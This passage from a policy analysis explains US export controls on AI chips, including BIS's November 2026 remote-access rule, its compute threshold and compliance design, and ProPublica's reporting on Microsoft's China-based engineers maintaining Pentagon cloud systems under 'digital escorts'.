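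That defense depends on the quality of the review, and Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious one, according to Outlook India. Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Stanciuc (2026), citing the same report in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. However, BIS rejected or left undecided about three-quarters of the chips that the companies requested. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would let lawmakers block such licenses, much as they can block arms sales.

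## The November 2026 rule on renting out computing power

The H200 licenses covered chips shipped to China. A Chinese company that wanted faster chips, or did not want to wait for Beijing to let the H200s in, could rent computing power in another country. BIS restricted this option on November 19, 2026, when it added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a license to send controlled chips to a foreign data center if it knows the data center gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

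BIS (2026) announced the rule on November 15 and said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and skipped the usual public comment before issuing the rule. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule. As of early December 2026, BIS was not known to have penalized anyone under it.

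### When a supplier needs a license

The license requirement applies to shipments to any foreign country, including close US allies. It covers the chips in 3A090, the servers in 4A090, related ".z" products, and the associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately (3A090.c). It applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'", as quoted by National Law Review. Only access for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country ("restricted companies" below) counts toward that threshold.

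BIS reviews rental applications case by case. According to Katten, it still applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales to the same companies. If a Beijing group's Singapore subsidiary wants to use a thousand of Nvidia's newest chips in Germany, it therefore has a better chance of approval if it rents them than if it buys them.

An operator can also need a license long after its chips arrive, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer. For example, a Thai operator might have bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rented 600 of them, or about 9.5 million TPP, to a Chinese company. If the customer asks in January 2027 to rent 900 in total, that would bring the total to about 14.2 million TPP, and the operator would need a license before agreeing. As Morrison Foerster points out, the requirement applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

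A supplier that ships chips without a license must notify the recipient that the restricted use needs a license and that whoever puts the chips to that use must get it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). These notices are useful evidence, since an operator that has received one would struggle to claim that it did not know the rule.

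Under the EAR's *de minimis* rules, a foreign-made product such as a server can fall outside US control if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. Holland & Knight notes that BIS does not let companies rely on those rules here if they have reason to know of a restricted use at any point in the chain.

### Counting to 12 million

An operator can find its total by multiplying the number of chips of each type that restricted companies can use by the TPP of that type, then adding the results:

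restricted TPP = Σ (chips available to restricted companies × TPP per chip)

National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
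| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low by earlier standards. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Four GB300 racks would need less than one megawatt at the ratio of chips to power given for G42's allowance, below the 10 megawatts in BIS's May 2025 advice.

It is also far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Running nonstop at that theoretical peak, the chips would still take more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. BIS wrote that it wanted to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a cluster of this size can serve a trained model to many users.

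BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. If a restricted company uses 400 H100s at one site (6.3 million TPP) and 500 at another (7.9 million), neither site crosses the threshold alone. If the sites are linked, the total of about 14.2 million does cross it, and the supplier needs a license. The link can be purely digital, but an ordinary internet connection presumably doesn't count, since almost every data center has one. The sites probably have to share something more, such as software that sends a customer's jobs to whichever site has free chips.

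Lawyers disagree about whether the threshold applies to each restricted company or to all of them together. Katten describes it as 12 million TPP for "a" restricted company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. WilmerHale describes a combined count of the access received by all companies the rule covers. BIS doesn't settle this in its explanation, which refers to "an entity" in one sentence and "companies" in others.

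The difference is large for an operator with many small customers. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each use 12.7 million TPP between them, so the operator needs a license only if BIS adds their use together. Combined counting fits the rule's wording slightly better, because the test is how much access the data center provides, not how much any one customer receives. Separate counting fits the rule's purpose better, because ten unrelated start-ups cannot train one large model together. Until BIS clarifies the point, an operator that wants to be safe has to count its customers together.

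The threshold is also based on capacity at a given moment, and none of the law firms reports a minimum rental period. If there is none, a restricted company that rents 758 H100s for one day crosses the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than 300 times as much computing.

A restricted company could also rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators without any operator crossing the threshold. It would have trouble training one model on chips scattered across 20 operators, but it could easily run copies of a finished model on them. BIS can respond by notifying a particular company that it needs a license for specified items (an "is informed" notice under the EAR).

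### Customers who train models for others, and recommender systems

The rule also covers renting through an intermediary. Holland & Knight reports that BIS counts an unrestricted customer's access if that customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order. For example, BIS would count the access of a Singapore firm that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Hangzhou.

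The last part of that description could apply much more widely. A Japanese developer that rents 5,000 chips and sells access to its chatbot to thousands of businesses might have a Chinese carmaker's European office as a customer. Under a literal reading, the developer is providing a model to a restricted company. BIS probably did not intend to count all 5,000 chips because of one subscription, but it is unclear which chips it would count.

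BIS exempted computing power that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be designed and used only for that purpose, and it can't generate new content. The supplier has to report the customer, the aggregate TPP and its own checks to BIS. A social media company that also trained a chatbot on the rented chips would lose the exemption.

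According to Katten, part of BIS's explanation contradicts the exemption, saying that operators serving recommender systems could continue for 90 days but would then need a license. The text of a regulation normally prevails over the accompanying explanation, so the exemption probably stands, but Katten advises companies to confirm this before relying on it.

### When a data center withholds customer information

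A supplier must also find out who its customer's customers are. In Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), BIS expects the supplier to get enough information about the data center's KYC checks to show that the supplier lacked "knowledge" of a restricted use. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies from Macau and D:5 countries. BIS's reason, as quoted in National Law Review, was to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

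Under the rule's text, a refusal is a red flag, and it "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" if the supplier does not clear up the doubt before shipping. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) and Jones Day read it this way. Other accounts give only part of this. WilmerHale writes that after a refusal the supplier has presumptive knowledge of a violation, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes only a red flag that the supplier must resolve before it proceeds.

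Under the presumption in Note 3, BIS can start from the operator's refusal, and the supplier has to show how it resolved the doubt. If a refusal were only a warning sign, BIS would need evidence that a supplier that ignored it knew who was renting the chips. The presumption also applies when an operator is "unable" to answer because it never checked its customers.

BIS did not list ways to resolve the red flag, but a supplier could probably do so with evidence that does not depend on the operator's cooperation. The simplest case is a small site with no links to others. If all its chips, including the new ones, add up to 8 million TPP, restricted companies cannot be using 12 million. For a larger site, an outside firm could examine the customer list and confirm the ownership checks without giving the supplier any names. It is uncertain whether BIS would accept this, though Note 3 calls for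 information about the checks and does not expressly require the list.

The KYC question is wider than the license test. A company headquartered in Singapore might have a 30% shareholder who lives in Shanghai. The operator's checks should find that shareholder, but the license test restricts the company only if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be treating control, as well as majority ownership, as enough to make someone an ultimate parent. An operator would be wise to record its reasoning in such cases, because BIS might later disagree.

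### How an operator could build for the rule

BIS has not published a technical design for complying with section 744.24. The design below is inferred from the rule and the law firms' advice, and BIS has not endorsed it.

| Layer | What the operator does | Evidence it yields | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | Traces each customer to its ultimate parent at sign-up, asks whether it trains models for others, and repeats the checks | Company records, shareholder lists, signed statements with dates | A customer hides its owner behind a nominee |
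| Quotas | Sets a limit on the TPP that restricted customers can use, separately and together | System settings and a log of every change | An administrator raises the limit |
| Segregation | Puts restricted customers on a separate group of chips | Network and scheduling settings; failed attempts to use other chips | Shared software moves jobs between groups |
| Metering | Adds up the TPP assigned to restricted customers across linked sites | Timed readings for each customer and site | Someone uses chips that the meter does not cover |
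| Alerts | Warns compliance staff well before 12 million | Alerts, with a record of who responded and how | Staff ignore or switch off the alerts |
| Records | Copies all of the above to storage that administrators cannot edit | A history that BIS or an assessor can check | The operator deletes records too soon |

The ownership check matters most because every later layer depends on its result. The safest approach is to treat a customer as restricted until it has shown that it isn't. The same applies to resellers, who rent chips in bulk and rent them out again. If a reseller will not identify its customers, the operator can count the reseller's whole allotment as restricted. Katten suggests that contracts ban resale and restricted use, and include the right to audit, suspend and terminate.

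Quotas matter more than metering because the threshold concerns access. Suppose a meter shows that a restricted customer used 300 H100s last month. If the customer could have used all 1,000 chips in a shared pool at any time, BIS could argue that it had access to 15.8 million TPP. A quota of 300 chips would limit both its use and its access to 4.7 million TPP.

Both should use TPP rather than chip counts, because operators replace their hardware. If an operator moves a customer from 700 H100s to 700 B200s, the customer's total TPP rises from 11.1 million to 25.2 million. A meter that counted chips would not record this increase, and the operator might have made the upgrade without being asked.

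An alert should leave the operator enough time to apply for a license. If restricted customers' use grows by 5% a month, an alert at 9 million TPP would give the operator about six months to apply or to refuse further orders before use reaches 12 million. A second alert at 11 million and an automatic stop just below 12 million would catch sudden jumps.

The system also has to add up a customer's computing power across linked sites before it approves a request. Otherwise, each site could approve 500 H100s for the same customer because its own total would be only 7.9 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping restricted customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

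An assessor could test much of this without relying on the operator's word. It could open an account for a test company with a Chinese parent, request 800 H100s across two sites, and see whether the system blocks the request. Tests like this would not detect a Singapore firm that trains a model and then sends the weights to Hangzhou, because the operator would see acceptable owners and normal usage and would have to rely on the customer's signed statement.

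### Services already running on November 19

Some operators were already renting more than the threshold to restricted companies when the rule came out. BIS gave them 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. An application still pending on that date does not appear to be enough. Operators that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions".

WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these operators would be breaking. The wording suggests that BIS would refuse them more American chips rather than fine them for the old service. That would be a serious threat to an operator that is still expanding, but a weaker one to an operator that has all the chips it wants.

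BIS also let shipments that newly required a license go ahead if they were already en route on the publication date and arrived within 30 days.

### Licenses for five countries

In the same rule, BIS began to require a license for controlled chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it judged the risk of diversion there to be unacceptable. A supplier now needs a license to send a single server of H100s to a Malaysian university, even if no foreigner will ever use it. A license is also necessary if one Malaysian company sells the server to another.

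BIS considers national security, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much its government helps with enforcement. It warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status under US export rules, or sanctions on companies there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

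Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each sale to BIS. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due by the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that ships on November 30 may have one day to file. BIS can learn from these reports where American companies' chips go in Southeast Asia, but not who rents them.

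WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception in section 744.24 for data centers run by US companies. An American cloud company can therefore bring 10,000 H100s into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese group.

### Did the older rule already cover renting?

The headquarters requirement of November 2023, in section 744.23(a)(3), covers controlled chips sent "for" a restricted company. Most companies understood this to mean the company that received the chips. BIS also now says the requirement "is not, and has never been" so limited, as quoted by Holland & Knight. On this reading, it also covers chips sent on a restricted company's behalf, for example if that company paid for them or was the data center's main remote user, with more than 50% of its computing power.

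The old and new requirements can therefore apply to different data centers. The table assumes that the restricted company has no other link to the site.

| Data center | Section 744.24: over 12 million TPP | Section 744.23(a)(3), as BIS reads it: over 50% | Five-country license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 200 H100s; a Chinese company rents 120 | No (1.9 million) | Yes (60%) | No |
| Germany, 10,000 H100s; a Chinese company rents 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No (10%) | No |
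| Malaysia, locally owned, 500 H100s; no restricted customers | No | No | Yes |
| Malaysia, American-owned, 10,000 H100s; a Chinese company rents 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No (10%) | No, but the supplier reports each month |

Operators worry most about the first row, because BIS's reading applies to sales made as far back as 2023. BIS advised voluntary disclosure for companies that had broken the requirement. But disclosing comes close to accepting BIS's reading, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

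BIS's best argument is that a data center that buys 200 chips because a Beijing company has agreed to rent most of them has, in an ordinary sense, bought them "for" that company. But the case against this reading looks stronger. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it had not published the 50% test before. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes the 2023 requirement as an end-user control, which would ordinarily concern whoever receives and uses the goods. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

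The May 2026 guidance does not help BIS much either. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it did not require data centers to stop using the chips they had, so an operator could fairly have concluded that its rental business was lawful. American courts are reluctant to uphold penalties against companies that had no fair warning of what a rule meant. BIS would therefore probably have more success penalizing operators that had the restricted company pay for the chips than those that only rented to it.

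### Whether BIS had the authority

The legal dispute arises because the Export Control Reform Act covers goods, software and technology, and renting out a computer sends none of these to the customer. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the view that cloud computing power is not an export is nearly 20 years old. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably" did not stop remote access.

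On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version. The House bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

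Critics can cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the authority for the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new law, and that Congress described it as expanding BIS's powers. BIS could reply that agencies often support bills that confirm powers they already have.

BIS's main answer is that it controls the chips, not the rental service. It calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", since it already required a license to send chips to restricted companies. This is a good argument for new shipments, because BIS has long restricted goods based on what the recipient will do with them, and a shipment to a data center is plainly an export. The argument is a little weaker when the chips' use changes later, because no goods move, though the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer supports it.

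It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, because an operator that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese customer since 2024 has neither shipped anything nor changed how the chips are used. That may be why BIS threatened such operators with future restrictions rather than penalties. No court is known to have ruled on any of these points by early December 2026.

Unlike the rule, the bill also aims to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Section 744.24 does not cover chips in the United States because BIS regulates exports and transfers abroad, as National Law Review explains. A Chinese company that needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia does not need one under this section to rent them in Virginia. This gap may be less urgent because US officials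 can investigate a data center in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor, but it is an odd result for a rule meant to keep this computing power from Chinese companies.

### Cost and privacy

Holland & Knight expects the rule to place a significant new burden on chip suppliers, cloud providers and data center operators. Much of that burden is technical. Legal 500 notes that cloud companies normally share chips among customers and move jobs between sites to keep the hardware busy. Both practices make it harder to determine how much TPP each customer can use. Reserving separate chips for restricted customers solves this problem but leaves some chips idle. If an operator reserves 1,000 H100s for restricted customers who use 700, it earns nothing on the other 300.

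American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* raised the broader objection that the Remote Access Security Act would limit innovation in the United States as well as abroad. That objection applies less to the November rule, which does not cover American data centers.

BIS limited the burden by setting a threshold, exempting recommender systems, sparing American companies from the five-country license, and choosing case-by-case review over a ban. The threshold gives less relief than it might, because four racks of new chips are enough to cross it. A supplier has to ask about customers at any site above the threshold, so even an operator with no restricted customers has to prove that it has none.

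The privacy objection is that operators have to tell their suppliers about their customers. A server maker or chip company may sell to those same customers, or invest in a rival cloud provider, so it could profit from the information. Contracts or local privacy laws will also forbid the operator to share the names of some customers' owners. Refusing for that reason is still a red flag under Note 3. Confirmation by an outside firm would ease the conflict, and BIS could say in its response to the comments whether it accepts this.

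Checking what customers do with the chips is more intrusive than checking ownership or metering TPP, neither of which requires an operator to look at a customer's data. The recommender exemption and the rule on training models for others both depend on the content of the work, but many cloud customers encrypt their work or forbid the operator to inspect it. A supplier that reports a recommender system to BIS may therefore have only the customer's word that the chips rank videos rather than train a chatbot.

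## Microsoft's foreign engineers and the limits of a certified cloud

BIS aimed its remote-access rule at a data center's customers rather than the people who administer its machines. The best-documented case of foreign administrators on a sensitive cloud involves government data, not exported chips. In July 2025, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade, supervised by Americans called "digital escorts". In June 2016, around the time the escorts started, Microsoft had announced a FedRAMP authorization for highly sensitive data.

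Microsoft and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, both confirmed that Microsoft used escorts, though DISA's spokesman at first could not find anyone at the agency who had heard of them. The dispute is over whether the escorts understood what they were typing and how much Microsoft had told the government.

### How an escorted session worked

The Pentagon required anyone who handled its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, and many of Microsoft's engineers were none of these. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft program manager who dealt with officials, told ProPublica that they had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. He thought the labor costs would make the cloud too expensive for the government, and Microsoft settled on escorts instead. A session had four steps:

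1. Something in the cloud needs fixing, and an engineer in China files an online ticket to take on the job.
2. An escort in the United States, who has a security clearance, picks up the ticket.
3. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, and the engineer briefly describes the job, such as updating a firewall.
4. The engineer sends the commands, and the escort pastes them into the government's system.

Because the foreign engineers never logged in, Microsoft could say that its global staff had no direct access to customers' systems. DISA said that the engineers only offered guidance to authorized administrators. Both statements may be accurate, but a harmful command does the same damage when an escort types it. The arrangement could stop sabotage only if the escort understood what each command would do.

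Many escorts probably lacked the skill to check the engineers' commands. Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, advertised an escort job in January 2025 with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and the advertisement described some technical skills as "nice to have". One of the company's escorts told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of sessions a month with Microsoft staff in China and couldn't tell whether the commands were safe. That escort was anonymous and had complained to Microsoft for years. But Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system and defends it, also said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. In his view, they were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data.

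Microsoft pointed to other safeguards, including automated code reviews and Lockbox, a process in which an employee in the United States reviews a request. Insight Global said it evaluated candidates' technical skills and trained them. Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer in China used a session to attack or spy on the government, but an attack would be hard to trace because the escort typed the commands and an ordinary system log would probably have recorded the escort's name.

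### Why certification did not stop it

FedRAMP's High baseline allows escorts. It includes MA-5(1), a NIST enhancement that lets maintenance workers who lack clearances or are not US citizens work on a system if a cleared and "technically qualified" person supervises them. According to ProPublica, NIST's recommendation dealt with on-site work, such as maintenance in a restricted government office. An escort there can see what the visitor touches, whereas Microsoft's escorts operated the system themselves on behalf of the foreign engineers.

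An assessor can easily confirm that every session had an escort with a clearance, but it is harder to tell from paperwork whether the escorts were technically qualified. An assessor could have tested this by putting disguised harmful scripts into practice sessions and counting how many the escorts caught. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Neither company has publicly described a test of the escorts' skill.

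The security plan that Microsoft sent DISA in February 2025 also gave reviewers little reason to look further. ProPublica published details of the 125-page plan that August. In a passage on "Escorted Access" about two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who requested access. Microsoft did not say that some of those people were foreigners living abroad or that the escort might work for a staffing company, and the plan never mentioned China.

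The description was accurate but incomplete, so an assessor who compared it with practice would have found no mismatch. Kratos said its work determines whether a company has documented its controls accurately. It did not say whether its staff knew that unscreened workers could be foreign. DISA accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, called this a case of officials "not asking the perfect question", though he also said Microsoft should admit that the practice was wrong.

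Officials could simply have asked where the people who write the commands live and what citizenship they hold. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had warned a Pentagon hotline about the escorts in 2024. DISA's inspector general looked into his warning, closed the case and passed the information to management.

### FedRAMP's five-year review of GCC High

Microsoft also used escorted engineers for GCC High, its office suite for sensitive government data, but government reviewers had a more general problem with the suite. The Justice Department approved it for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessment, and FedRAMP began its review that April. ProPublica reconstructed the review in March 2026 from internal records and interviews.

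The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out these locations. The reviewers suggested starting with the email service alone, and one said the team never got past it. By October 2023, the reviewers had put in 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions, and FedRAMP's interim director ended the review.

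Microsoft objected, and at a meeting that December the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took its side. (Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was no connection.) FedRAMP restarted the review in 2024 with a new director and a new team. The team got through two of the suite's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks. Several agencies already used the product, and the team thought a refusal would affect them too much.

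Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and never received that verdict. John Bergin, who represented the company, argued that FedRAMP had set no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same level of detail, which weakens that argument. Bergin also said that FedRAMP accredits the assessors and should take up any complaint with them.

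Bergin's second argument fairly describes how the system is supposed to work, but the system leaves the government dependent on firms paid by the cloud company. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms that had assessed GCC High, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they had struggled to get enough information from Microsoft to assess the product adequately. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision.

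In a separate case in December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. It accuses her of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling colleagues to do the same during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture was not charged and says it reported the matter itself.

FedRAMP has less capacity to catch such problems than it used to. By March 2026, it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The General Services Administration, which houses the program, told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job was to make sure agencies had enough information, not to determine whether a service was secure enough. BIS's abandoned standard for foreign data centers would have relied on the same assessors without a FedRAMP review, so BIS officials would have had to spot for themselves anything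 an attestation left out.

The Justice Department's experience suggests how easily officials could have missed Microsoft's use of foreign engineers. The department allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver, yet a Justice employee said officials learned about the engineers in China from ProPublica. Microsoft acknowledged that its written plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020.

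### What the Pentagon did

Within days, on July 18, 2025, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud (Nextgov, *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems*, 2025). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for a two-week review of whether other suppliers did anything similar (DefenseScoop, 2025). Microsoft then confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, its lower-cost government cloud. It would not say whether the replacement engineers would be in the United States or whether it would keep using escorts.

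In late August, Hegseth announced further steps, described in the Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. The Pentagon had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern documenting a breach of trust. The Pentagon required an outside audit, at no cost to taxpayers, of the code and other submissions from Chinese nationals. Hegseth also ordered a separate investigation into whether the program had harmed the Pentagon's cloud systems. All Pentagon software vendors had to find and end any Chinese involvement in those systems. ProPublica noted that it was unclear who would carry out the audit.

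The Pentagon is not known to have published the results of the audit or the investigation. It did not answer questions about their status in December 2025, and in July 2026 ProPublica reported that the Pentagon could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything. Investigators may have found nothing, or something too sensitive to publish.

In September 2025, the Pentagon limited work on its cloud systems to "personnel from non-adversarial countries", according to revised requirements quoted by ProPublica. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the particular code or system involved. Cloud companies must keep logs that identify the escort and the engineer, including the engineer's country of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

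Congress then put the ban into law. The defense policy act that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to bar individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from "direct or indirect access" to its cloud systems, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. The ban on indirect access covers Microsoft's earlier arrangement, in which its foreign engineers had no direct access. The act also required a briefing to the defense committees by June 1, 2026.

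Hegseth first reacted by writing on X that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain or access the Pentagon's systems, ProPublica reported. The September requirements are narrower and still allow an engineer in India to do so with a qualified escort.

### When an administrator's access counts as an export

The Pentagon's citizenship rule was a condition for its suppliers. The test under the EAR is whether controlled technology or source code has been released to a foreign person. Under the definition of a release in the August 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an administrator who could open a controlled file but never does has probably not received anything. If an administrator in Shanghai does open it, that is an export to China, just as emailing the file there would be.

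By this test, most escorted sessions were probably not exports of controlled technology, since an error message on a shared screen rarely reveals any. But a session could reveal controlled technology if a customer's chip design were left open on the screen. No agency is known to have accused Microsoft of an export violation over the sessions.

Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty through encryption. Under section 734.18(a)(5), sending or storing technology or software is not an export at all if it meets four conditions:

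- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it. It has to stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the recipient, or between their security boundaries (a company's internal network, for example), each within a single country. Nobody may give a third party the means of decryption. The sender and the recipient can be the same, as when a company stores its own files.
- The encryption meets FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, or a successor to it, and the company manages its keys according to NIST guidance. Equally effective methods also qualify.
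- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a D:5 country. Data that only passes through one over the internet does not count as stored there.

Under the second condition, the result depends on who holds the key. Suppose a chip designer in Texas stores a controlled design file with a cloud provider in Singapore, and some of the provider's administrators work in China. If the designer encrypts the file before uploading it and keeps the key, the administrators can copy the encrypted file without receiving any technology. BIS expressly states that the ability to access material encrypted this way is not a release or an export.

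If the provider holds the key, a third party has the means of decryption, so the exemption no longer applies. The upload is then an export to Singapore, and if an administrator in China opens the file, that is another export, to China. Either export may need a license. The encryption method and the location of the disk can be the same whether or not the provider holds the key.

Many cloud companies offer an intermediate arrangement, in which the provider's key service stores the key and the customer decides who may use it. BIS does not say in section 734.18 whether this gives the provider the means of decryption. A reasonable test is whether the provider's staff could use or copy the key without the customer's agreement, which an assessor can check by having the staff try.

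The exemption covers sending, taking and storing data, but it does not mention computing. A server normally has to decrypt data before processing it, so a company that trains a model on controlled files in a foreign data center probably cannot rely on the exemption for the training itself, unless confidential computing keeps the files encrypted inside the chip.

### Controls on administrators, and the evidence they leave

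| Control | How it works | Evidence it leaves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved just-in-time access | Administrators have no permanent rights. Each request names a machine, a task and a time limit, and a second person approves it | Requests and approvals that an assessor can compare with actual logins | A harmful task that the approver does not understand |
| Customer-held keys | The customer keeps its keys where the provider's staff cannot reach them | Key-use logs; a failed attempt by the provider's staff to read a file | Sabotage, and data that a server has decrypted to work on |
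| Session recording | The system saves every command, with the names of the people who wrote and entered it | Recordings, stored where administrators cannot edit them | Harm that nobody recognizes on replay |
| Nationality and location rules | Only staff with approved citizenship, in approved places, can take a ticket | Staff records, ticket assignments and login locations | An approved employee who passes on someone else's commands |

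Microsoft's Lockbox sounds like the first control, although the company declined to give details. A second approval adds little if the approver, like the escort, can't read the script.

Session recordings are more useful for reconstructing an attack than for spotting one. If "hundreds" of sessions a month means 500, Microsoft's contractors handled 6,000 a year with staff in China. An assessor who replayed 60 random sessions would have a 1% chance of picking any particular one, and might not recognize the harmful command in it. The Pentagon's new log requirement mainly helps establish who wrote what.

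A provider could go further and stop accepting commands typed or pasted during a session. The engineer would submit a script in advance, a qualified reviewer in an approved country would read it, and the system would run only that exact version. An assessor could then compare the fingerprints of the approved script and the one that ran. This would require reviewers who can read the code, and Microsoft wanted to avoid the expense of employing more of them in the United States.

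Rules on nationality and location are easy to confuse. A Chinese citizen may work in Canada, and a Canadian may work in Beijing, where Chinese officials can pressure anyone. Login records show where a connection appears to come from, but an employee can disguise this by connecting through a computer elsewhere. Passports are better evidence of nationality, and payroll records are better evidence of where someone works.

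BIS puts less weight on nationality than the Pentagon does. Under section 734.20, a company outside the United States that may lawfully receive controlled technology can share it with some employees from third countries. One way to qualify is to screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries, such as regular travel there, business ties or pay from there. The company must keep the screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer. BIS states that nationality alone does not bar anyone. Substantive contacts are a better measure of divided loyalties than a passport, but they are as hard to check as an applicant's employment history.

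### What carries over to AI chips

The Pentagon was a trusted customer, worried about some of Microsoft's staff having access to its data. With exported AI chips, the customer may be the party that export controls bar. Customer-held encryption keys would have helped keep the Pentagon's stored files from Microsoft's administrators, but in a Malaysian data center they would also help a customer hide what it was training. The operator could still count how many chips each customer could use, so quotas and meters would still work.

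BIS does control one kind of access to hardware, the license key. Since December 2024, a key that allows or renews the use of controlled hardware or software has needed the same authorization as the product it unlocks. If BIS later imposes a license requirement on the product, the next key needs a license too. A supplier whose servers need a new key every year could therefore have to stop renewing it for an operator that BIS has put on the Entity List. The rule does not cover day-to-day running of the machines, because an administrator's ordinary password is not a license key.

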